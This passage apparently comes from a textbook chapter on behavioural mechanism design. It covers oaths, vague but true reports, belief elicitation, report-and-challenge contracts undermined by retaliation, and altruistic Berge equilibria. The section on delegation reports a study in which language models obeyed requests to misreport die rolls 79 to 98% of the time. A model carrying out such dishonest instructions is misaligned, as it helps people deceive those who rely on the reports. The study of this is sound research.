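In the tax game, people gained by lying. An oath could do more when people misreport even though they gain nothing by it. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, using second-price auctions in Paris. They assigned each of nine bidders a value for the item, from 24 to 84 units. Bidding one's own value is weakly dominant, but someone with a value of 24 hardly ever wins, and so rarely loses anything by bidding 38.

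One group of 18 people bid for real money, and another bid hypothetically in return for a fixed fee. A third group also bid hypothetically, but before entering the laboratory each person could sign a form swearing "upon my honour" to tell the truth. Seventeen of the 18 signed.

| | Bids at the lowest value, as a share of that value | Bids at all values, as a share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 159% | 106% |
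| Hypothetical | 145% | 104% |
| Hypothetical, under oath | 110% | 104% |

The oath mainly restrained the bidders who had nothing to lose by overbidding. It raised the share of bids exactly equal to the bidder's value from 5.5% in the hypothetical auction to 16%, but the share within 10% of it stayed at 70%. Jacquemet and colleagues based their conclusion that people bid sincerely under oath on a statistical test that detected no departure from the truth, but with 18 people such a test can easily miss a real one.

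Jacquemet and colleagues then auctioned the "adoption" of a dolphin through a donation to the World Wide Fund for Nature, where nobody could know the bidders' true values. Of the real-money bids, 26.7% were zero, compared with 1.1% under oath. They suspect that many of the zeros came from people who wanted to leave the auction. Of the hypothetical bids, 47.7% were more than the bidder had earned in the experiment, compared with 18.9% under oath.

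An oath seems to work better when people can see that a wrong answer would be a lie. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, a later experiment by Jacquemet and others, an oath halved the number of falsehoods when the instructions reminded people that "a lie is a lie", and had a weaker effect under neutral wording. This suggests adding an oath to a plain question such as "Are you a beginner or an expert?", because an applicant who swears to tell the truth and then picks an abstract label such as "Option B" hasn't broken the oath.

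Oaths can also help people trust one another. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2015), players swore to tell the truth before they exchanged messages and played a coordination game. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, and players believed each other's messages more. This could be dangerous in court, because friends of Dan's who trust one another's promises will find it easier to agree on a joint lie. The oath should therefore cover what the witnesses tell the judge.

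### True answers that mislead

Someone who has sworn to tell the truth can still be vague. In the models of lying costs, only lies carry a penalty, so a person who hates lying will look for a true message that brings the same reward as a lie. The die-rolling experiments could not show this because participants had to report a single number.

Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, let subjects give vague answers as well as precise ones. Each of 231 students drew a random number from 1 to 10 and earned half a dollar for each point they reported. In one task they had to report a single number. In the other they could tick as many numbers as they liked, and a computer picked one of the ticked numbers at random to determine their payment. A report counted as true if it included the number drawn.

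Suppose a student draws a 6. Reporting "6" earns 6 points, and ticking 6 and 10 earns 8 on average. The highest average she can get while including the true number is 8.33, by ticking 6, 9 and 10. A student who draws a 1 can average 7 by ticking 1, 8, 9 and 10. If everyone chose the true report with the highest average, they would earn 8.3 points on average, compared with 5.5 if everyone gave the exact number and 10 if everyone lied fully. Honest people can therefore get about 60% of the gain from lying by being vague.

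In one version, 97 students took part anonymously while the software recorded their draws:

| | One number only | Several numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students who lied | 43.3% | 30.9% |
| Average report | 7.62 | 8.13 |

Sixteen students lied when they had to give an exact answer but told the truth when they could be vague. Fifteen of them had claimed a 10 in the exact task. The 51 students who told the truth in both tasks also took advantage of the option to be vague, and their average report rose from 5.6 to 6.9. An experimenter who counted only lies would prefer the task that allowed vague answers, although it cost more.

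Some people avoid even this kind of evasion. Of the 67 students who told the truth when vagueness was possible, 16 reported a single number below 10, giving up money they could have had without lying.

The students were vaguer when the experimenter could link their names to their reports. Three quarters of these students ticked several numbers, compared with about half of the anonymous students, and they ticked more numbers. About half of their vague reports were unbroken ranges, such as 6 to 10. Ticking that range is worth slightly less than ticking 6, 9 and 10, but it makes the student look less calculating.

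A designer who relies on lying costs must therefore also check that no type can get an outcome meant for another type by sending a true message. "I have experience of delicate work" fails this check if a beginner who has done such work once can truthfully say so.

One solution is to allow only answers that exclude each other. Another is to treat a vague answer as the least favourable of the cases it covers. If Sun and Papadokonstantaki had paid for the lowest number ticked, ticking 6, 9 and 10 would have been worth 6, and nobody could have gained by being vague. This rule is harsh on people who don't know the exact answer. Vagueness can also be useful where people have little reason to mislead. Sun and Papadokonstantaki cite an experiment by Wood in which people passed on more accurate information when they could choose between precise and vague messages.

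### Reporting through someone else

People can also avoid telling a lie themselves by having someone or something else tell it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting ten sixes would earn an extra 25 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had a simple computer program report for them, each instructing it in a different way.

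| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Type in each roll | 95% |
| By stating rules | Say which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | Pick one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

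In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was offered, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues expected the last two methods to encourage cheating, because they let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing that they are asking for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit makes no false statement about any die, so the dial resembles a neutral label. The researchers didn't expect the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who stated rules. Apparently, people find it somewhat easier to lie when they don't submit the false number themselves, even if they dictated it.

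The exact percentages depend on the definition of honesty. The researchers counted people with the dial as honest only if they chose the most accurate of its seven settings, so someone who moved it one notch for a few extra cents counted as a partial cheater. The 95% is also unusually high for a die-rolling experiment, probably because the rolls appeared on a screen and the experimenters could know them.

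A human go-between can protect the designer from dishonest reports. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. Köbis and colleagues then offered 975 other people money to follow these instructions. About half of those asked to cheat fully gave up the money and reported honestly. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 obeyed such requests far more often, one 79% of the time and the other three 98%, though newer models may behave differently. The best remedy the researchers found was a sentence at the end of the instructions that forbade misreporting the die rolls. It worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, much as the specific oaths worked better than the moral ones.

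Agents are less useful when the people reporting through them can choose them. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Taxpayers who can choose their accountant may do the same. The designer can avoid the problem by asking the person who knows the decisive fact to report it directly. Most people probably won't mind, since 74% of the participants who had tried both reporting and delegating said they would rather report for themselves in future.

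### When explaining the reward backfires

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that when people are paid for accurate answers, explaining the payment rule in detail can make their answers less truthful.

They told students the chance π that a computer had picked a red urn and not a blue one, then asked them to state that chance. A student who reported q could win $8, with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The overall chance of winning is

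π[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − π)(1 − q²) = 1 − π + π² − (q − π)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so the truth, q = π, is always best. If the chance of red is 80%, the student faces these odds:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told everyone that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else they explained:

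| Further information | False reports |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| A description in words of how the prize is decided | 24.5% |
| The exact chances for each report, and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| The exact chances for each report | 41.5% |

The students with no further information usually repeated the number, so the task did not confuse most people. Those who saw the exact chances, without the calculator, tended to move their reports towards 50%. In the table, reporting 70% instead of 80% loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, for an average loss of one point, worth 8 cents. A student who wants some protection against bad luck may accept that loss. Another group started without the figures and saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in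 the last two.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition in which men were more confident of winning than equally successful women. Men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did when participants were not given the exact figures. The gap fell to 4 points, which could have been chance, when they were. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of many such tests by the same three researchers, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage truthful answers.

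The figures probably lead people to treat the question as a choice between gambles. Jacquemet and colleagues similarly found that people bid less sincerely when the oath was combined with real payments for the auction than under the oath alone. But detailed payoff information does not always have this effect. In the hiring experiment, most beginners who had to make a plain statement told the truth even with the payoff table in front of them, perhaps because a false claim offered no protection against bad luck.

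Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding the rule's details from participants, although only one of the 60 students who weren't given them asked to see the rule. They would rather ask simpler questions with clearer rewards. If a decision depends only on whether someone thinks an event is more than 30% likely, the designer can ask exactly that. This question is less precise than asking for a percentage, but it prevents the evasions in Sun and Papadokonstantaki's experiment because the designer sets the boundary and only one answer can be true.

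### What to put on the form

For the hiring problem, these results suggest a form with one decisive yes-or-no question, such as "Have you done this job unsupervised for at least a year?" The answer gives the employer enough information to assign the contracts. A finer scale would give applicants more small lies to choose from, and a free-text answer would let beginners say something true and flattering.

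Applicants should answer this question themselves, even if an agency or a computer program fills in the rest. Just before answering, they could retype a sentence such as "I will correctly state whether I have done this job unsupervised for at least a year." The form could add that nobody can get themselves a better contract by answering falsely. That is true in the hiring problem, but an employer whose contracts reward lying should not claim this. The employer can show the full table of contracts to anyone who asks.

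The employer should try these features one at a time. Most of the experiments changed only one feature, and the auction shows that an oath and a real payment can work against each other, even though each seems sensible.

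## Buyers, sellers and fines: when reciprocity breaks a mechanism

An employer who asks applicants how skilled they are has to rely on their honesty, because nobody else knows the answer. If two people know the same fact, the designer can have one of them check the other and fine whoever lies. In the standard theory, this makes even people who don't care about honesty tell the truth. In laboratory tests it has often failed, partly because people who have just paid a fine will give up more money to hurt the person who caused it.

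### A price that depends on quality

Suppose a seller is making a component that only one buyer can use. It may turn out good and be worth 70 to the buyer, or poor and be worth 20. Before either knows which, they agree on a price of half the value, either 35 or 10. Once the component exists, both can see how good it is, but a court can't. Economists call such a fact *observable but not verifiable*.

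A contract to pay 35 if the component is good is useless, because the buyer will tell the court that it is poor. A fixed price gives the seller no reason to take care over the work. If they bargain over the price later, the buyer can push it down once the seller has paid for the work. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

A court can still enforce a contract in which the price depends on what the two parties say. But Maskin's monotonicity condition limits which pricing rules such a contract can fully implement in Nash equilibrium. A price of 10 is right for a poor component. If the component is good, buying it for 10 is an even better deal for the buyer, and the seller likes a price of 10 as much as before. Trade at 10 has not fallen in either party's ranking, so a mechanism that fully implemented the rule would have to set a price of 10 for the good component too.

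### Report, challenge and counter-offer

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, escaped this limit by having people move in turn. The version below, with its numbers, comes from an experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*:

1. The buyer reports that the component is worth 70 or 20.
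2. The seller accepts the report or challenges it. If the seller accepts, the buyer pays half the reported value and the game ends.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer immediately pays a fine of 25 and gets a counter-offer, which is to buy the component for 5 more than the reported value (75 or 25).
4. If the buyer accepts the counter-offer, the seller receives that price and the buyer's fine as well. If the buyer rejects it, there is no sale, an outsider destroys the component, and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

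The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second:

| | Seller accepts the report | Seller challenges, buyer takes the counter-offer | Seller challenges, buyer rejects the counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 70, reported as 70 | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| Worth 70, reported as 20 | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| Worth 20, reported as 20 | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

Theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last move. The counter-offer tests the report. A truthful buyer loses 30 by taking it and 25 by rejecting it, so they reject it. A buyer who has reported a good component as poor gets 20 by taking it and loses 25 by rejecting it, so they take it. The seller can foresee this and challenges only lies, because challenging a truthful report costs a sale and a fine, while challenging a lie brings in 50 instead of 10. The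 buyer of a good component therefore gets 35 for telling the truth and 20 for lying, and tells the truth. Nobody would report a poor component as good, because that only raises the price. The threat of a fine is enough to produce this outcome, so the parties never pay one.

This pattern is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each person's plan is best at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. There is another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer reports 20 for a good component and plans to reject any counter-offer. A seller who expects this takes the 10, because a challenge would mean losing 25. Subgame perfection rules this out because carrying out the threat would cost the buyer 45, so the threat is not credible. The mechanism therefore depends on buyers not giving up 45 just to hurt the seller.

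Moore and Repullo proved that with three or more people, and at least one divisible good that everybody wants, a mechanism with up to three stages can implement almost any rule. Their general proof uses integer games, but a simple sequence of reports and challenges is enough if people can pay one another and the stakes are bounded. In that case, each person's preferences need to be known to only one other person.

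### Buyers who feared an unfair challenge

If such mechanisms work, it is puzzling that hardly anyone uses them. To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment at the University of Melbourne in which 348 students each spent 20 rounds as a buyer or a seller, with a new partner nearly every round. They deliberately kept the chain of reasoning short, because in earlier experiments by Sefton and Yavas, mechanisms with 8 or 12 stages that should have worked in theory did worse than a 4-stage one that should not have.

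In the half of the rounds where both students knew exactly what the item was worth, buyers still reported a good item as poor 30.8% of the time. The rate settled at about a quarter in the last four of these rounds. The later moves almost exactly matched the theory's predictions. Sellers challenged 93.4% of the lies and only 4.1% of the truthful reports of 70. Buyers took the counter-offer more than nine times in ten after a lie and never after telling the truth. At those rates, buyers earned about 23 units on average by lying and about 33 by telling the truth (ten units were worth one Australian dollar).

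A follow-up with 90 people showed why so many buyers made this mistake. In each round, Aghion and colleagues asked buyers how likely they thought a challenge was, and paid them for accuracy:

| | Buyers' average belief | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges a truthful report of 70 | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Seller challenges a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

Given how often sellers actually challenged reports, a buyer could expect to earn about 30 by telling the truth and about 26 by lying. Given buyers' average beliefs about those challenges, the expected earnings were about 17 for the truth and about 37 for a lie. A buyer who thinks an honest report has more than a 25% chance of being challenged should lie even if the seller is certain to catch the lie, because a caught liar still gets 20 and an honest buyer who is challenged loses 25.

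In 73% of the cases where buyers honestly reported a good item, their stated beliefs implied that lying would pay more. Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the truth-telling came from a preference for honesty. Stated beliefs are an imperfect guide, since the true rates were near 0% and 100% and any error could only pull the answers towards the middle. But another test, which did not rely on stated beliefs, stopped sellers from challenging a report of 70. Lying with perfect information then fell by 15.6 percentage points, and among buyers who had already played ten rounds it fell to 7.1%. The mechanism without this challenge is simpler but unsuitable for many contracts, because it works only when just one party's preferences depend on the facts or when both parties' preferences always change together.

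Experience did not correct every buyer's fear. A buyer who always lies never sees how sellers treat an honest report. In the follow-up, 27% of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall, and this group told 64% of all lies.

### A little doubt about the facts

In the other rounds, each student's information was right only 95% or 90% of the time, and the buyer's and seller's errors were independent. A surprise challenge can then make an honest buyer doubt what they saw, a weakness that Kartik and colleagues' mechanism avoids. For example, a buyer who has seen signs of a poor item may honestly report 20 and then face a challenge. If they infer that the seller saw signs of a good item, they will value it at 45 on average, so the counter-offer of 25 will seem worth accepting. But if honest buyers accept it, sellers gain by challenging them as well as dishonest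 buyers.

The rate at which buyers understated a good item rose to 45.9% when the information was 95% reliable and 52.2% when it was 90% reliable. Buyers lied about as often with 99% reliable information as with 95%. Sellers who had seen signs of a poor item challenged a report of 20 about a fifth of the time, up from 4.8% with perfect information. According to Novikov, the theory is just as discouraging, because if the designer's rule is not monotonic, an arbitrarily small doubt gives any mechanism for it an unwanted equilibrium.

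### Small lies and retaliation

Aghion and colleagues had deliberately made revenge expensive. A buyer caught in a lie could reject the counter-offer, but would then give up 45 to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents for each dollar of harm. Hardly any of these buyers rejected it.

Revenge costs buyers much less when they can tell small lies. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, studied a seller who could make a good more valuable through costly effort, and a buyer who could report any of several values. Buyers typically reported slightly less than the good was worth, and sellers often didn't challenge these lies. When a seller did, the buyer rejected the counter-offer about 80% of the time, so there was no sale and both paid large fines. Given the choice, most pairs preferred to trade without the mechanism.

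Random mistakes can't explain the rejections, because buyers would then also have accepted counter-offers that they should have rejected. Two weeks earlier, Fehr and colleagues had given the students a questionnaire about their readiness to return harm. Buyers who scored high on it told significantly more small lies, presumably because they knew they would reject a counter-offer and expected sellers to guess this.

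To see why small lies are the problem, suppose the component could also be worth 60. It is actually worth 70, and the fines are still 25. A buyer who reports 60 faces a counter-offer of 65:

| | Reports 60 | Reports 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain if the seller lets the lie pass | 5 | 25 |
| What rejecting the counter-offer costs the buyer | 5 | 45 |
| What the rejection costs the seller | 115 | 75 |

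After the small lie, rejecting the counter-offer costs the buyer only 5, because they have already paid the fine and the good would cost nearly as much as it is worth. If buyers reject 80% of the time, a seller loses 2 on average by challenging the small lie and gets 30 by letting it pass. So even sellers who care only about money have good reason not to challenge.

### Adding reciprocity to the model

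In Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, each person maximises

πᵢ − ψᵢλᵢπⱼ,

where πᵢ is their own money and πⱼ the other person's. The number ψᵢ is the most that person i would ever pay to destroy one unit of the other's money. The number λᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how wronged they feel. It is 0 if they expect at least what the agreed price would have given them, and 1 if the other person is treating them as badly as possible. A buyer who lied and then paid a fine still feels wronged in this model, because they end up with less than an honest sale would have brought, even though the lie was their own.

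Let v be the true value, p the price that goes with the false report, p̂ the counter-offer, and F_B and F_S the buyer's and seller's fines. A buyer facing a challenge rejects the counter-offer if

ψ_B > (v − p̂) / (p̂ + F_B + F_S).

A seller who expects this rejection will challenge only if their own wish to hit back is strong enough, which requires

ψ_S > (p + F_S) / (v − p + F_B).

For the small lie, these thresholds are 5/115, or about 0.04, for the buyer and 55/65, or about 0.85, for the seller. They differ because the buyer has already paid a fine when deciding whether to retaliate, whereas the seller can still avoid one by not challenging. Aghion and colleagues estimate from the 2014 experiment that people would pay between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of a seller's money after a justified challenge. Those people would reject the counter-offer after a small lie, and sellers equally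 willing to pay to retaliate would not challenge the lie. After the large lie the buyer's threshold is 0.60, so the same people would take the counter-offer, as nearly all of the Melbourne students did.

Fehr and colleagues proved that every mechanism of this form has this weakness if its price depends on the value. For some distribution of tempers, the same for buyers and sellers, every equilibrium involves some lying by buyers. If the buyer's threshold is the lower one, this happens when everyone's temper lies between the two thresholds. Otherwise, it can happen when half of the people are very vengeful and half are not vengeful at all, so that a quarter of pairs match a vengeful buyer with a seller who is not.

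### Larger and smaller fines

In the standard theory a larger fine is always at least as good as a smaller one. In the example with values of 20, 60 and 70, any fine above 10 is enough if people care only about money. The table shows what happens when the buyer and the seller face the same fine and the component is worth 70:

| Fine | Chance of an unfair challenge above which reporting 20 beats the truth | Cost to the buyer of each unit of revenge after reporting 60 | The same after reporting 20 |
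|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2% | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

(The second column assumes that the seller is sure to challenge a report of 20 and that the buyer then takes the counter-offer.)

A large fine reassures nervous buyers that telling the truth is still best for them, but it also makes it cheaper for angry buyers to retaliate. With a fine of 100, even the large lie is fairly safe, because harming a challenger costs the buyer only 0.20 per unit of harm, which is within the estimated range. So although a larger fine makes the mechanism stricter for people who care only about money, it makes sellers more reluctant to enforce it among people who retaliate.

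A small fine fails in a different way. With a fine of 11, a buyer who reports 20 and accepts the challenge ends up with 34, only 1 less than for an honest report that the seller accepts. Almost any worry about an unfair challenge then makes the large lie more attractive than honesty. When Fehr and colleagues cut the fine substantially, many buyers reported the lowest possible value and took the counter-offer, and only 34.5% of reports were true. Buyers still rejected 65% of counter-offers after small lies, as one would expect, since the fine does not affect what the rejection costs them in the formula. Only 36% of pairs kept the mechanism when they could drop it.

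Fehr and colleagues also tried giving buyers a stronger incentive to be honest by lowering the price they paid when the seller accepted their report. Small lies became rarer and sellers challenged more of them. But buyers still rejected many counter-offers, some overstated the value because they feared being challenged even if they told the truth, and only 35% of pairs kept the mechanism.

The parties could avoid small lies by letting the buyer choose only between "good" and "poor". This helps if components come in two distinct grades. If values vary smoothly, a component just above the dividing line is worth hardly more than the counter-offer, so the buyer can again take revenge by calling it poor and lose almost nothing.

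### Making use of the seller's anger

The formula for sellers suggests removing their fine, because sellers challenge more readily when it is small. In theory the mechanism does not need this fine, since a seller who challenges an honest buyer already loses the sale. Removing it in the example would lower the seller's threshold for the small lie from 0.85 to 0.46. However, buyers already expect too many unfair challenges, and the fine should help reassure them.

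Fehr and colleagues' *retaliatory-seller mechanism* builds on Moore and Repullo's but arranges the payoffs so that sellers feel wronged exactly when they ought to challenge. The seller's anger then helps to expose the buyer's lie, whereas in the original mechanism the buyer's anger makes the lie harder to expose. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that the new mechanism is more robust and achieves high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

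The appendix shows that the new mechanism is better than the original by one theoretical standard but not by another. Unlike Matsushima's detail-free mechanisms, it requires the designer to know something about how vengeful the participants are. A contract that relies on the seller's willingness to retaliate might fail with a seller who hates conflict.

### Reporting at the same time

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, changed the order of moves instead. In their two-stage *simultaneous-report mechanism*, the parties report at the same time. In theory, the mechanism can fully implement any social choice function when the parties know the facts, and it still works when they are slightly unsure of them.

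The theory also assumes less about how people reason. Backward induction requires a buyer to keep believing that the seller is rational even after a challenge that should never have happened. Chen and colleagues use *initial rationalizability*, which requires only that people be rational and begin by believing that others are rational, that others believe the same, and so on. After a surprise, they may believe anything. This weaker assumption allows for cases like the buyer who took a surprising challenge as evidence that the component was poor.

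Simultaneous reports may also provoke less anger than a challenge does, because a seller who states a value before seeing the buyer's report isn't accusing anybody. Chen and colleagues say that the mechanism is robust to a wide variety of behavioural assumptions, not only to resentful buyers.

In their experiments, the mechanism did well at getting the truth, whether or not participants knew the facts exactly. It beat several earlier mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency. It could also lead both parties to invest efficiently when each had to spend money before trading. People were willing to use it when they had the choice, unlike most pairs in Fehr and colleagues' experiment.

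The order of moves also matters for fines that rely on honesty. In Kartik and colleagues' mechanism, the person who pays the fine has no move left afterwards, so they cannot retaliate within the mechanism, though they may still do so outside it.

### Talking before signing

The students in these experiments did not write the contract they played under. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that this matters, because real parties would discuss beforehand how each meant to behave. A seller could promise never to challenge an honest report, and the Melbourne results suggest that a buyer who believed this would lie less. Aghion and colleagues agree that this is worth testing in an experiment.

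Talking could also make things worse. A buyer might use the same conversation to threaten to reject every counter-offer. In the standard theory the seller should ignore this threat, because the buyer would lose money by carrying it out. But a seller who knew that buyers had rejected four counter-offers in five would have good reason to believe it.

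## Agents who act for one another: the limits of altruism

If angry participants weaken a mechanism, a designer might hope for participants who wish one another well. Theorists have modelled this goodwill in two ways. In the first, people count others' gains as partly their own and then pursue what they want, as in the standard theory. In the second, they set their own interests aside and choose whatever is best for the others. The second leaves the designer with fewer options, although it sounds more generous.

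### Choosing for the other person

The French mathematician Claude Berge proposed the second idea in 1957. Messages m form a *Berge equilibrium* in state θ if, for every person i and all messages m′₋ᵢ that the others could send instead,

uᵢ(g(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m′₋ᵢ), θ).

As long as person i keeps their message, the others cannot get i a better outcome, even if they all change their messages together. A Nash equilibrium instead requires that i cannot get a better outcome by changing their own message while the others keep theirs.

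Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both defect and get 2 each. In the only Berge equilibrium both cooperate and get 3 each. If Alice cooperates, Bob would cut her payoff from 3 to 1 by defecting. Joint defection is not a Berge equilibrium because Bob could raise Alice's payoff from 2 to 4 by cooperating. With two players, a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which they have swapped payoffs.

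Colman and colleagues report that in most experiments with this game, about half of the choices are cooperative, even when people play only once. But concern for others' welfare could also explain this. If Alice adds α times Bob's payoff to her own, and α is above ½, she does better by cooperating whatever Bob does.

The two approaches differ more when people's interests conflict. Suppose Alice wants her bedroom and Bob's to be different colours, and Bob wants them to be the same. Whatever the colours, one of them would be happier if the other repainted, so there is no Berge equilibrium unless they choose at random. *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (2019) cites a three-person game that has none even when players choose at random. This matters to a designer because full implementation requires an equilibrium in every state.

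### A king-maker among altruists

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain ask what a designer can fully implement if people play Berge equilibria. One of their test cases is Maskin's king-maker rule. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are choosing a holiday. Ann writes down either "Ben" or "Cleo", and those two each write down a destination. The person Ann names is king, and the king's destination wins. The rule accepts Ben's favourite and Cleo's favourite. Their rankings are:

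| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Sea | Hills | Lake |
| Ben | Sea | Lake | Hills |
| Cleo | Lake | Hills | Sea |

The game works when people are self-interested. A king always picks their own favourite, so every Nash equilibrium leads to the sea or the lake, and both are possible. For instance, the lake is an equilibrium outcome if Ann names Cleo and both Ben and Cleo write "lake", because Ann then gains nothing by naming Ben.

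This game has no stable outcome when the players are altruists. Whatever message Ben sends, Ann can name Cleo and Cleo can write "sea", which gets Ben his favourite. In the same way, Ann and Ben can always get Cleo the lake. A stable outcome would have to give Ben the sea and Cleo the lake, and no destination does both.

A different mechanism would not help. Suppose a mechanism had one Berge equilibrium that led to the lake and another that led to the sea. The lake is Ann's worst outcome, so her message in the lake equilibrium must lead to the lake whatever the others send, because otherwise Ben and Cleo could get her something better. Similarly, the sea is Cleo's worst outcome, so her message in the sea equilibrium must always lead to the sea. If Ann sent her lake message and Cleo sent her sea message, the outcome would have to be both the lake and the sea, so no such mechanism exists.

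Alice and Bob ran into the same contradiction with their holiday, although they were self-interested. Adding a third self-interested person removes it. In a Nash equilibrium, the designer only has to stop Ann from changing the outcome while Ben and Cleo both keep their messages. Ben can therefore send one message in the lake equilibrium and another in the sea equilibrium, so that Ann's and Cleo's messages never conflict. In a Berge equilibrium, Ben and Cleo can both change their messages, so Ann's message alone has to stop them from reaching an outcome she prefers.

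### Why only a dictator is left

The king-maker rule is one case of a general theorem. A rule is *weakly efficient* if it never accepts an outcome when everyone strictly prefers another. Savva and colleagues prove that if every strict ranking of the outcomes is possible, any weakly efficient rule that a designer can fully implement in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the same person's favourite outcome, however large the group.

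In the proof for three people, suppose nobody is a dictator. Then for each person there is a state in which the rule accepts something other than that person's favourite. This outcome is the person's *disappointment*. Now suppose each person sends their message from the equilibrium that leads to their own disappointment, even though these equilibria may belong to different states. The resulting outcome w cannot be better for anyone than their own disappointment, because each person's opponents were already doing their best for them.

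Suppose that in a new state each person ranks first everything that beat their disappointment, then w, then the rest. As long as a person keeps their message, the others cannot get them anything better than w, so the mixed messages are a Berge equilibrium and the rule must accept w. Therefore no single outcome beats all three disappointments, because everybody would prefer such an outcome to w and the rule would be inefficient.

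A voting cycle produces exactly such an outcome. Suppose a beats Ann's disappointment, b beats Ben's and c beats Cleo's, and consider a state in which these three outcomes top everyone's ranking in this order:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | c | b | a |
| Ben | a | c | b |
| Cleo | b | a | c |

Efficiency requires the rule to accept a, b or c. If it accepts a, then a is a new disappointment for both Ann and Cleo, who prefer b. Ben's old disappointment was already worse than b. So all three have a disappointment worse than b, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises if the rule accepts b or c. The general proof also covers larger groups and cases where two of the three outcomes coincide.

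Self-interested people are easier to design for. Savva and colleagues show that every rule implementable in Berge equilibrium is also implementable in Nash equilibrium. With two people the reverse also holds, because the designer can swap Alice's and Bob's forms, so that each makes for themselves the choices an altruistic partner would have made for them. With three or more people the reverse fails, as the king-maker rule shows.

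Maskin's mechanism relies on the designer being able to identify a lone dissenter. This is not possible with Berge equilibrium, where the relevant deviations are those by everyone except one person. If Ann and Ben report one state and Cleo another, Ann and Ben may have deviated from an agreement with Cleo, or Ben and Cleo may have deviated from one with Ann, and the designer cannot tell which.

### What the theorem leaves open

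The theorem does not apply if the designer knows of an outcome that everybody dislikes. For example, when people are choosing partners and all of them would hate to stay single, the set of stable matchings is implementable in Berge equilibrium. Leaving everyone single is at least as bad for each person as any other matching, so the designer can always choose that outcome when messages conflict.

The behaviour is also extreme, because Ann's opponents must do whatever is best for her, however little she gains and however much Cleo loses, and most kind people don't act like that. A related idea is *Kantian equilibrium*, in which each person asks what would happen if everyone changed their behaviour in the same proportion. It too gives cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but John Roemer has shown that in some economic settings it allows efficient rules without a dictator. A designer who sees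 people cooperate in a dilemma therefore can't infer which institutions would work for them. *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare* (Haller 2024) summarises results on how Berge and Kantian equilibrium are related.

### Goodwill as a taste

If people simply value others' gains, the designer faces a standard problem in which people rank outcomes differently than selfish people would, and their altruism often helps. In *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2012), Kucuksenel shows that the best mechanisms supply public goods closer to the efficient level as people become more altruistic, and that altruistic people trade more often than selfish ones. For instance, if a buyer values each dollar the seller receives at α dollars of their own, paying a dollar more costs them only 1 − α dollars, so they gain less by understating what a good is worth to them.

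Such results mostly concern partial implementation, so they do not contradict the dictatorship theorem, which is about full implementation.

Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, study people who return kindness as well as harm. Each person maximises

πᵢ + yᵢκᵢκⱼ,

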